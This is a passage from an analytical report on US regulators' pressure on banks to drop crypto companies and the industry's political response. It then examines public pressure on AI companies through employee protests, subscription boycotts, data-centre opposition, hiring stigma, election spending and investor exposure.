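Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks; and the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In 1995 the OCC began to organise its examinations around nine kinds of risk (OCC and FDIC, Federal Register, 2026). Most were financial, such as the risk that borrowers will not repay, but one was reputational risk, the chance that public disapproval of a bank's customers or conduct will harm the bank. The FDIC later added reputational risk to its own manuals.

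An examiner who considered a customer disreputable could therefore criticise the bank for keeping it. The criticism might be only a remark in a meeting, or it could lower the bank's official rating. If a small company's account earns the bank $20,000 a year, keeping it is not worth risking a dispute with a supervisor.

Customers rarely learn why a bank closed their account. US law does not require banks to give a reason, and it forbids them to reveal that they have reported a customer for suspicious activity. Conversations between banks and examiners are also confidential. A company dropped because of a regulator's hint may receive the same letter as one whose banker dislikes crypto or suspects money laundering.

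Other industries had made this complaint before crypto. In 2013 the Obama administration began Operation Choke Point, which it presented as a campaign against fraud. Payday lenders and gun dealers said that officials were pressing banks to drop lawful businesses. The Justice Department confirmed in August 2017 that the operation was over. Crypto executives later called their own experience "Operation Choke Point 2.0".

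### From the first letters to the bank failures

The FDIC began restraining banks' crypto activities before the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks*, a report by the agency's inspector general, found that the FDIC sent certain banks "pause letters" between March 2022 and May 2023, asking them to pause or not expand their crypto activities and to provide more information. In April 2022 the FDIC also told all the banks it supervised to notify it of any crypto business they had or were considering.

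In November 2022 FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, collapsed when customers tried to withdraw money it did not have. On 3 January 2023 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued their *Joint Statement on Crypto-Asset Risks to Banking Organizations*. It lists eight risks, including fraud, false claims about deposit insurance and sudden withdrawals. It says banks are "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any type of customer. But the agencies also say that it is very likely unsafe for a bank to issue crypto-assets on a public network or hold such assets for itself, and that they have significant concerns about banks that concentrate on crypto.

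Silvergate, a small California bank, was the clearest example. It lost most of its crypto deposits after FTX collapsed and announced on 8 March 2023 that it would close. Four days later New York's regulator shut Signature, a larger bank with many crypto clients, during a wider panic that also brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

Their customers then had to find new banks. The bitcoin mining company MARA, which had banked with Signature, opened an account elsewhere and deposited $70 million. Six days later, the new bank told MARA that it no longer served crypto companies, according to testimony by MARA's chief executive, Fred Thiel (House Financial Services Committee, 2025). In June 2023, Anchorage Digital, which stores crypto for institutions, got thirty days' notice from a bank it had used for over two years. The bank said it was not comfortable with the transactions of Anchorage's crypto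 clients.

### A campaign or ordinary caution?

The committee's Republican staff argue that regulators used informal pressure to cut a lawful industry off from banks while Congress was still working on rules for it. They say at least 30 companies and people lost accounts, citing a podcast interview with Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has backed more than 100 crypto companies. The figure therefore comes from the industry, not from a survey. Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould endorsed the staff's conclusions in OCC (2025), but his opinion is not independent, because he had testified at the committee's 2023 hearing that regulators were discouraging banks.

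The regulators' defence is that crypto companies can withdraw their deposits all at once. That risk would worry a supervisor who had no opinion about the morality of crypto. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of deposits, $4 billion of it from crypto companies, and those companies withdraw half of their money in a week. If the bank has to raise the $2 billion by selling bonds that have fallen to 90 cents on the dollar, it must sell bonds with a face value of about $2.22 billion and take a loss of about $220 million.

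Silvergate's collapse fits this defence well, but whether Signature's does is disputed. Adrienne Harris, who ran New York's financial regulator at the time, said blaming crypto was a "misnomer" because crypto clients had withdrawn money roughly in proportion to their share of the bank's deposits.

The two accounts can both be partly true, since a supervisor with good reasons to worry can still put improper pressure on a bank. Some banks may also have acted on their own initiative. Hayden Adams, the founder of the crypto exchange Uniswap, complained of losing a personal bank account in January 2022, two months before the first pause letter. But regulators were already wary by then. In November 2021 the OCC had told national banks to get its written agreement before starting certain crypto services.

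### What the released letters show

The letters became public through a lawsuit by a consultant to Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange. On 3 January 2025 the FDIC released 25 pause letters that it had sent to 24 banks. McDermott Will & Emery (2025), a law firm, points out that in some letters the FDIC told banks to pause or not to expand, while in others it only asked for information.

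The FDIC released another 175 documents in February 2025 (FDIC, 2025). Its new acting chairman, Travis Hill, said that banks had almost always met resistance, including repeated requests for information and months of silence, and that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying". Hill had criticised the policy before taking over. His summary would be hard for outsiders to check, because the release consists of nearly 1,000 pages of heavily redacted scans, according to FinReg Foundry's *FDIC Crypto "Pause Letters"*.

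The inspector general's findings are more persuasive because they date from October 2023, when the policy's defenders were still in charge. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that the FDIC had set no timetable for answering banks that received pause letters and had not explained what would end a review. A bank could therefore wait indefinitely without receiving a refusal it could challenge.

The letters are weaker evidence about closed accounts. The FDIC says the 24 banks wanted to pursue crypto activities themselves, for example by offering crypto products to their customers. The House committee's staff nevertheless write that the agency used the letters to force banks to stop serving crypto companies. Delaying a bank's plan to let its customers buy bitcoin is different from making it close a crypto exchange's payroll account. Still, a cautious banker might have concluded that the FDIC would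 dislike a bank serving crypto companies as well as offering crypto products.

There is also little direct evidence that regulators acted because of crypto's bad reputation. The reasons the staff quote from the letters concern customers' confusion, for example over whether deposit insurance covers crypto. The joint statement lists eight risks, and reputation is not among them. Scandals such as FTX probably made officials more willing to believe the worst of the industry, but their stated objections were about fraud, legality and bank runs.

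### Fairshake and the 2024 elections

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, also sued crypto companies. It treated most crypto tokens as securities, sued Coinbase in June 2023 and reportedly had more than 50 staff working on crypto cases. Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen's firm became the main funders of Fairshake, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

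Fairshake and two sister groups spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections, according to Deccan Herald's *The crypto industry spent more than $130 million on the election*. They spent about $40 million of it to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted strict oversight of crypto. The groups also supported pro-crypto candidates in both parties. Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state* lists about $10 million each for two successful Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, and a similar amount against Katie Porter in California's Democratic primary.

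Brown lost to Bernie Moreno, a former blockchain entrepreneur, by less than four percentage points. Donald Trump carried Ohio by about eleven points on the same day, so Brown might well have lost without Fairshake's advertisements. But other politicians had seen the risk of opposing the industry. Stand With Crypto, a lobby group that Coinbase launched, counted 253 supporters and 115 opponents of crypto among the winners in the House of Representatives.

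### New rules and a new law

Trump, who had promised to make the United States "the crypto capital of the planet", took office in January 2025. The SEC soon withdrew accounting guidance that had discouraged banks from holding crypto for customers. Early that year, the OCC and FDIC stopped examining banks for reputational risk.

On 7 August 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", directing regulators to remove reputational risk from their guidance and to look for banks that had turned customers away because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The OCC has since investigated alleged debanking at large banks, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *From Operation Chokepoint 2.0 to Fair Banking* (2025).

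In April 2026 the OCC and FDIC turned the change into a formal rule, which took effect on 9 June. The two agencies may no longer criticise or penalise a bank over reputational risk, or encourage it to drop a customer for that reason. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026.

The agencies justify the rule partly by citing the OCC's finding that its reputational risk ratings did not help predict which banks would fail once it had accounted for their ordinary financial ratings. This is a reasonable argument against the ratings, but it isn't conclusive, because supervisors may have persuaded banks to drop their most controversial customers, leaving few banks for such customers to harm.

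Congress also gave part of the industry a law it wanted, the GENIUS Act. The act sets licensing rules and standards for companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The bill failed its first Senate vote on 8 May 2025, when Democrats demanded a ban on officials profiting from stablecoins (ABA Banking Journal, *Stablecoin legislation hits roadblock in Senate*, 2025). They were objecting to the Trump family's crypto businesses. The bill passed later that spring and summer, and Trump signed it in July.

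### The defeats of 2026

The industry's main goal was the Clarity Act, which would have split supervision of crypto between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, giving the smaller agency most of it. The House passed a version in 2025. On 15 September 2026 the bill fell at least ten votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, according to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Opponents thought it too lenient, and Democrats also refused to support a bill that would let Trump profit from crypto.

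Brown was running for the Senate again, and Fairshake soon committed $30 million against him. This time he won.

| Ohio Senate race | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto groups' spending against Brown | about $40 million | about $64 million |
| Brown's share of the vote | 46.4% | 49.7% |
| Republican's share | 50.2% | 45.5% |

The figures come from CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026), and those for 2026 are based on about 97% of the vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 election, so the national mood probably helped Brown that year as it had hurt him in 2024. Two races with opposite results are weak evidence that the money decided either one.

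The industry spent roughly $200 million nationwide, according to CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*. Fairshake had won 29 of its 34 races when CNA published its count the next day, with several still undecided. But a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. Only three of the six House candidates on whom Fairshake spent at least $1 million had won.

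Candidates also campaigned against the spending. Some progressive Democrats won primaries partly by attacking their opponents' ties to crypto, and Brown promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd". But he had softened on crypto itself, telling the *New York Times* that it had a role in the economy. He could now chair the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees part of the industry, according to The Block's *Former Sen. Sherrod Brown defeats Jon Husted* (2026).

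The GENIUS Act remains law. Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen think the Clarity Act is unlikely to progress for two years. They expect Democrats to investigate Trump's crypto businesses instead.

### Did the pressure slow the industry?

The price of bitcoin is a rough guide to the size of the sector, and its movements do not match the timing of the pressure from bank regulators. Bitcoin fell from about $69,000 in November 2021 to below $17,000 at the end of 2022, before the joint statement and the bank failures. It then rose to more than $75,000 by election night in 2024, while the officials the industry accused were still in office. In January 2024 the SEC, which was suing Coinbase at the time, allowed funds that hold bitcoin to trade on stock exchanges, which made bitcoin much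 easier to buy.

Political favour did not protect bitcoin's price either. The price began to fall steeply in October 2025, under the friendliest administration the industry had ever had. The day after the Democrats' victory, bitcoin was trading above $80,000.

Venture funding fell further and stayed low for longer. Galaxy, a crypto investment firm, counted about $30 billion of investment in crypto start-ups in 2022, about $10 billion in 2023 and slightly more in 2024. Trouble with banks may have discouraged some investors. But the price crash, the FTX fraud and higher interest rates would have reduced funding anyway, and venture investment fell in most other industries too.

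The number of developers changed less. Electric Capital, a venture firm that tracks contributors to public crypto software, counted between 22,000 and 24,000 a month in its reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024. It found that the American share had halved since 2015, to 19%. That decline began long before the pause letters, so it must also have other causes, such as the growth of software industries elsewhere.

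Some companies did plan to leave. In 2023 MARA announced that it would move half its revenue offshore, and Thiel blamed American regulation. Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, told Congress that Singapore was drawing away capital and jobs. Both men were asking for friendlier rules, so they had a reason to stress the risk of companies leaving. The American share of the world's bitcoin mining, MARA's own business, was almost the same in mid-2026 as in January 2022, so there was no exodus in that industry.

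Individual companies clearly suffered. Anchorage's chief executive said the company laid off a fifth of its staff because it had lost banking services, and the House committee's staff argue that start-ups without revenue were hurt most because they had little cash. Start-ups that never opened would not appear in any count of closed accounts. The pressure probably delayed the industry, lost it money and ended some young companies, but its effect was too small to distinguish from the crash and recovery of the whole market.

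The political effect is easier to see. The industry spent about half a billion dollars over two elections. Coinbase alone gave Fairshake and its sister groups more than $75 million during the first, some of it set aside for 2026. The closed accounts gave executives a grievance that sounded fair even to people who disliked crypto. Lawsuits were probably a stronger motive for the biggest donors, since the SEC had sued both Coinbase and Ripple. Crypto money had also entered politics earlier, when FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest donors in the 2022 elections.

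### Cutting an industry off from banks after 2026

The new rule restricts supervisors but not banks. Some commenters on the draft wanted it to stop banks from choosing to reject customers on reputational grounds, but the agencies replied that this was outside its scope. Campaigners can therefore still ask a bank to drop an industry, as they did with coal, and the bank may agree. One commenter warned of an "economic heckler's veto", in which a powerful customer or investor threatens a bank's reputation to get its way. The rule does not prevent this unless a regulator takes part.

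A large bank may hesitate to exclude an industry publicly, because the executive order told regulators to look for banks that had rejected lawful businesses, and a public exclusion could attract an inquiry. A bank that quietly declined new customers one at a time would be harder for regulators to detect, but campaigners would have no public announcement to help them persuade others.

Supervisors can still object to a customer because of fraud, money laundering or financial danger. For example, they can criticise a bank for lending too much to one industry, even if the bank then lends less to that industry. They may not use such concerns as a pretext, and the agencies will treat an action that shuts a whole industry out of banking as possible evidence of pretext. The FDIC mostly gave permitted kinds of reasons in its pause letters, so the ban on reputational risk might not have prevented them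 by itself. The banks would have had a better argument under the provisions on pretext.

A future administration could repeal the rule by the same process that created it. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 can hold hearings, but Trump could veto a bill to overturn it, and his appointees still run the agencies.

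## Public pressure on AI companies so far

AI companies have staff, customers, offices and building sites, so campaigners have more ways to put pressure on them than they had with Bitcoin. In 2018 academics and employees objected to military uses of AI. By 2026 the largest protests were against data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models.

### Two disputes over weapons in 2018

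In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened an AI research centre with Hanwha Systems, part of a business group that made cluster munitions. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries signed an open letter organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They pledged not to visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president made the promise almost immediately, and the researchers called off the boycott within a week.

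A few dozen respected people could make a serious threat against KAIST because a university needs foreign collaborators. But its president also said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, and the centre stayed open, so although the boycott won a public promise, it may not have stopped any research.

Google employees objected to the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 several thousand of them signed a letter arguing that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Google then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

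No law or shortage of money forced Google to leave Project Maven, so its exit is good evidence that employees can change what a company does. The exit made less difference to the Pentagon, which turned to other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company that sought military work, took over much of the project. In 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

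In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge, Google removed the passage on weapons from its principles, citing global competition over AI. Its employees had less influence by then. In 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

### Cancelling ChatGPT

The "QuitGPT" campaign began in early 2026 by asking people to cancel their subscriptions to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Its organisers objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a group supporting Donald Trump, and that the US immigration service was using a tool built on OpenAI's technology.

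The campaign grew quickly at the end of February because of a dispute over military work. Anthropic, a rival developer, had refused a Pentagon request to remove safeguards that kept its models from selecting targets autonomously (Ellmen 2026, *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors*). OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Many people deleted ChatGPT that weekend, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's US download chart.

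QuitGPT soon counted about 1.5 million participants. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users, so even if every participant had left for good, it would have lost only about one user in 600. If all of them had been among its roughly 50 million paying users, it would have lost 3% of that group. But the campaign's total included people who had only signed up to the campaign or shared its message, so the actual loss was probably well below that.

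OpenAI kept the contract, but within days it added wording to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. OpenAI's own employees were also complaining, so the new wording can't be attributed to customers alone. Customers who switched to Claude moved their spending to another frontier AI company, which may have hurt OpenAI but did not reduce spending on AI.

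### Protests and hunger strikes

Protesters who want AI development itself to stop have had less success. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, calling on the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Neither company agreed to these demands. Trazzi ended his strike for health reasons after a little over two weeks, and Reichstadter ended his after about a month.

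The strikes drew press coverage but did not prevent either company from operating as normal. To meet the strikers' demands, the companies would have had to give up their main business, whereas OpenAI only had to reword a contract.

Opponents of data centres have been far more numerous. They held 142 protests across 42 states in one weekend in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). They also had an advantage because developers usually need permission from a local council whose members want to be re-elected.

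### How Americans turned against data centres

In an August 2025 poll for the climate news site Heatmap, 43% of Americans were in favour of a data centre near their home and 42% were against. A year later, 15% were in favour and 75% were against, including 61% who were strongly against. NewsGhana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers* reports that 51% were against in February 2026 and 71% in May. In May, 63% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 and 78% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris were opposed.

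Other polls find less opposition, but they also show it rising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. The survey let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and a quarter did. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) asked about a site within three miles and found that opposition had risen from 28% in January to 50% in October. After the November elections, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found that a majority were still opposed.

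Local governments responded. Early in 2026 Heatmap News knew of just over 60 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or restrictive rules. By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, as Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you*. By late October, Ellmen reports, more than 500 municipalities had blocked or curbed it. On 3 November voters backed a ban or a pause in 38 of 41 local ballot measures, according to an early count by the election site Ballotpedia that Kump (2026) cites in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*

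The figure of 500 overstates how strict the restrictions are. The National League of Cities kept a narrower and admittedly incomplete list of moratoriums and bans. When the list launched in 2026, it included 76 places, some of which had tried and failed to pass such measures, and only three had permanent bans, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026). One of the three was Monterey Park in California, where 88% of voters approved the ban. Most of the other places on the list had chosen temporary moratoriums, often to allow time for further study.

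Some of these places adopted restrictions before any developer had applied, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Such a pause may deter developers from applying, but it could equally cover land that nobody wanted to build on. Tilton (2026) found in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that bans are most common in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones.

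States have been more cautious. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide pause. According to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), the state will not issue discretionary environmental permits for up to a year to data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, unless it had already accepted the application as complete. Officials will use the time to write common standards. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project that the town of Jay wanted, according to Bridges's *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (2026).

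### How much building the opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. From April to June the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion. Developers may have stopped proposing projects in hostile places, so the drop does not necessarily mean that opponents were losing.

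The largest technology companies expected to spend $745 billion on new facilities and equipment in 2026. The projects that opponents disrupted in six months were worth about a quarter of that amount, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A project's value includes money that the developer would have spent over many years, and a project that starts six months late still counts at its full value.

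Heatmap News counted at least 25 data center cancellations in 2025, when nearly 100 projects faced some opposition. About 40% of projects that meet sustained opposition are eventually cancelled, according to Gizmodo's *Data center project cancellations quadrupled in 2025 as locals fight back*.

Many of these projects might have failed anyway. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, expected only about a tenth of the projects then under way to be completed. Developers often propose more sites than they can use, so some of the cancelled ones probably lacked a customer or a power supply. Blocking projects like these prevents very little construction.

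That explanation doesn't fit Amazon's retreat in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has about 233 data centre buildings, more than almost anywhere else in the world. In 2026 Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus there, about four times its assessed value, and applied to build four data centres. Residents objected, and in October the company agreed never to build data centres on the land and to give the county 25 acres and $5 million for its housing fund, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026).

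Amazon believed the zoning rules allowed the project, and it had already paid for the land. The county gets about 39% of its budget from taxes on data centres, so its leaders had a strong reason to approve more. Both sides gave up money, which makes this one of the clearest successes for public pressure on any AI company. But the project was only four buildings, in a county where Amazon has invested more than $63 billion since 2011.

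In Utah, opponents got the investor Kevin O'Leary to scale back a data centre campus that had been approved for about 40,000 acres beside the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The president of the state senate asked for a 75% cut. O'Leary refused, then agreed within days to roughly halve the site, telling NBC News that there was no choice.

### Power bills, water or AI?

If people oppose data centres mainly because they fear higher electricity bills, the opposition should fade once a company pays for its own power. A cheaper or quieter data centre will not satisfy people who object to AI itself, and their complaint would be closer to a core stigma, like the one attached to private prisons.

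Opponents of local AI data centers most often object to their use of resources. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* asked opponents to explain their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that water and power were also the main concerns at hundreds of local government meetings, where 90% of comments were negative.

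Mike Greenfield, whose firm conducts Heatmap's polls, thinks the growth in opposition to data centers is "mostly about energy costs", according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026). TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* (2026) also lists rising electricity costs as one of the main reasons.

The Annenberg survey supports Greenfield. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, but the share of people expecting AI to have a bad effect on the country did not change significantly. Heavy AI users were much less pessimistic about AI than non-users, but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% against 64%). A growing dislike of AI therefore can't explain the increase in opposition to data centres.

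Public opinion of the AI industry could explain why so many people were ready to object to data centres. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear power plant. People weighed the good and bad points of the other three, but judged data centres largely by their view of the AI industry. Gallup's polling supports this finding. In March, 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, although many people find nuclear power frightening.

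In a June survey of more than 3,200 adults, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, enough to cover more than 16 years of higher household bills if a data centre added $50 a month. But 22% wanted over $1 million.

By October people were even harder to persuade to accept data centers. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes a poll of 2,500 registered voters, most of whom said no payment would be enough. When a developer offered residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 each, some compared the offer to a bribe.

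Higher bills alone do not explain why people would turn down so much money. They may fear losing their water supply or doubt that the company would keep its promises, and neither concern need have anything to do with AI. It is also easier to refuse money when the offer is hypothetical. Most likely, people who already distrusted the AI industry were receptive to publicity about power and water, which turned their distrust into opposition to particular buildings.

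The opposition also seems to depend on circumstances in the United States. In *The opposition to data centers* (2026), the polling firm Public First calls it a "uniquely American phenomenon" for now. People in other countries have also heard about the dangers of AI, so a general fear of AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

### Where the buildings go instead

Some of the projects that one town refuses will go to another. In North Carolina, more than 30 local governments have paused data centre construction. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that two Republican legislators there argued against the moratoriums on these grounds, writing that if the state did not build data centres, Virginia or another country would.

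An adviser on data centre projects told the Los Angeles Times (*'You're a liar.'*, 2026) that investors who have a choice avoid California because of its high costs, regulations and protesters. California and Oregon may lose more than half of their market share, while Texas is likely to become the largest market within three years. Gizmodo reported that local opposition caused no data centre cancellations in Texas in 2025.

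But moving a project takes time, and the new site needs land, permits and a lot of electricity. Capacity under construction in the United States fell in 2025, for the first time in five years, because growth around Chicago and Dallas did not make up for declines in northern Virginia, Silicon Valley and elsewhere. If projects had simply moved, the total should have kept growing with demand.

Local opposition was only part of the reason, as developers were also waiting for permits and electricity. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) called old power grids and slow connections a far greater risk to the building boom than local opposition. It was written in February, before most of the local restrictions existed, so opposition probably matters more now. The two obstacles also overlap, because a developer turned away from a site with a good grid connection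 may wait years for another.

Texas may not remain an easy alternative. In 2026 it halted new grid connections for data centres pending an audit, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Some developers avoid the grid by building their own gas-fired power stations, which addresses the complaint about electricity bills but causes pollution. Amazon has permission for a station that could become the country's largest single source of carbon dioxide.

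When China banned Bitcoin mining, higher electricity use in American mining states offset about a third of the reduction. Making a similar estimate for data centres would require tracking each rejected project to see whether its owner built the same capacity elsewhere, and how much later. The delays are likely to be longer for data centres, which take years to build, whereas Bitcoin miners could ship their machines abroad within weeks.

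### Pay and recruitment

A company with a bad reputation may have to pay its staff more. In *Social Stigma and Executive Compensation*, Novak and Bilinski (2018) found that chief executives of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies earned more than comparable executives elsewhere. They interpret the difference as compensation for the personal disadvantages of running a company people look down on, including worse prospects of moving to a respectable one.

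Chief executives are a tiny part of the workforce, so *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, by Krueger, Metzger and Wu, is more useful here. Using Swedish employment records, it finds that workers in environmentally sustainable industries earn about a tenth less than similar workers elsewhere. The gap is larger for highly skilled workers and has grown over time, which is consistent with such workers accepting lower pay for work they approve of. Sustainable firms were also better at recruiting and keeping highly skilled workers.

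Oil companies and wind farms differ in more than reputation, including how dangerous the work is and how much profit there is to share, and researchers can adjust for only some of these differences. But even if the whole pay gap reflects disapproval, an AI company could easily afford to pay a tenth more. An engineer on $500,000 a year would cost it another $50,000, far less than the computers the engineer uses. Disapproval would slow the company only if some people refused to work there at any salary.

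A few people, out of a workforce of thousands, have left frontier AI companies for moral reasons. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of OpenAI's robotics hardware team, left in March 2026 over the Pentagon agreement. Both gave up senior jobs to protest publicly.

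Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in a 2025 report that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. If reputation helped cause this, it moved skilled people from one frontier AI company to another, as when one arms maker sells a missile factory to another.

AI companies also don't seem short of applicants. The pay packages of $100 million or more that Meta offered a few researchers in 2025 are poor evidence of stigma, because Meta was competing with other AI companies for scarce skills. A rise in the number of qualified people who turn down AI jobs for lower-paid work in other fields would be better evidence, but there is little sign of that so far.

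### Polls, money and the 2026 midterms

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58% of Republicans. That share had not changed since the spring. People can hold such an opinion for years without voting on it, but a data centre gives them something specific to vote against.

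The AI industry had prepared for the elections by copying crypto's Fairshake. Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments, opposed candidates who wanted strict state laws on AI. Its first donors included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules and is unrelated to the polling firm of a similar name.

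Candidates noticed the polls on data centres. In POLITICO's polling, supporting data centre construction slightly helped a candidate in January but was a disadvantage by October. Trump suggested that developers pay local people a "dividend", but Heatmap News reports that Democrats attacked data centres heavily in their campaigns and won easily.

Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in that year's elections and the pro-safety groups did well. It did not think AI had decided many votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Rasmussen Reports describes the impact of data centres on the elections as huge, but Democrats also gained from a national mood that had many other causes. A pro-safety group that backed Democrats would therefore have looked successful whatever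 voters thought of AI.

The local measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding only about data centres. In 28 of the 41, more than 70% of voters chose a ban or a pause. According to Transformer, strong national AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature. Trump has said that communities which refuse data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

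## Investors and AI companies

AI companies make up so much of an ordinary pension fund that many people who oppose a data centre near their home probably own part of the company that wants to build it. Seven AI companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) account for about a fifth of the MSCI World index, which tracks shares in rich countries (Caldecott, 2026, *What do investors believe about AI?*). Selling AI shares would therefore be a much bigger decision for an investor who finds AI disreputable than selling tobacco shares was for CalPERS.

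### Why ethical funds own so much technology

ESG funds began building large technology holdings in the early 2000s. Ellmen explains that fund managers saw no serious objection to technology companies, which paid well, had good relations with local communities and caused little pollution. Exclusion screens also push money towards technology. If technology is 20% of the market and a fund drops oil, tobacco and arms companies that make up another 10%, technology becomes 22% of what remains.

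AI has weakened the environmental part of this case. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have net-zero targets, but their emissions are rising sharply as they build data centres. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* that, as of August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had neither published their emissions nor set a net-zero target. Investors would once have complained, but many have gone quiet since the political backlash against climate policy. Emissions reporting was due to become mandatory in November because of a California law, not shareholder pressure.

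Norway's oil fund is also heavily exposed to technology companies. In early 2025 they were nine of its ten largest shareholdings, and at the end of 2024 they had made up 19% of the whole fund, according to Portfolio.hu's *Trump hiába kukázná az ESG-t, Norvégia nem tágít* (2025). The fund talks to them about misinformation and the ethical use of AI. The size of these holdings helps explain why Norway's parliament worried later in 2025 about rules that might force the fund to sell.

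### What an AI screen would have to exclude

Some savers want AI out of their portfolios (Aylward, 2026, *Can investors with ethical considerations really avoid AI?*). But no large fund seems to have excluded AI companies as a group by early December 2026.

One difficulty is deciding which companies to exclude. A screen on developers of frontier models would exclude Anthropic, but also Alphabet and Meta, which have large advertising businesses, and SpaceX, which has a large rocket business. Extending the screen to suppliers of chips and computing power would also exclude Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft and Amazon. Michael Lofley, a financial adviser quoted in The Daily Upside's *It's Not Easy Being Green in the Era of AI*, thinks avoiding all the companies that merely use AI could eventually be "like avoiding every company that uses the internet".

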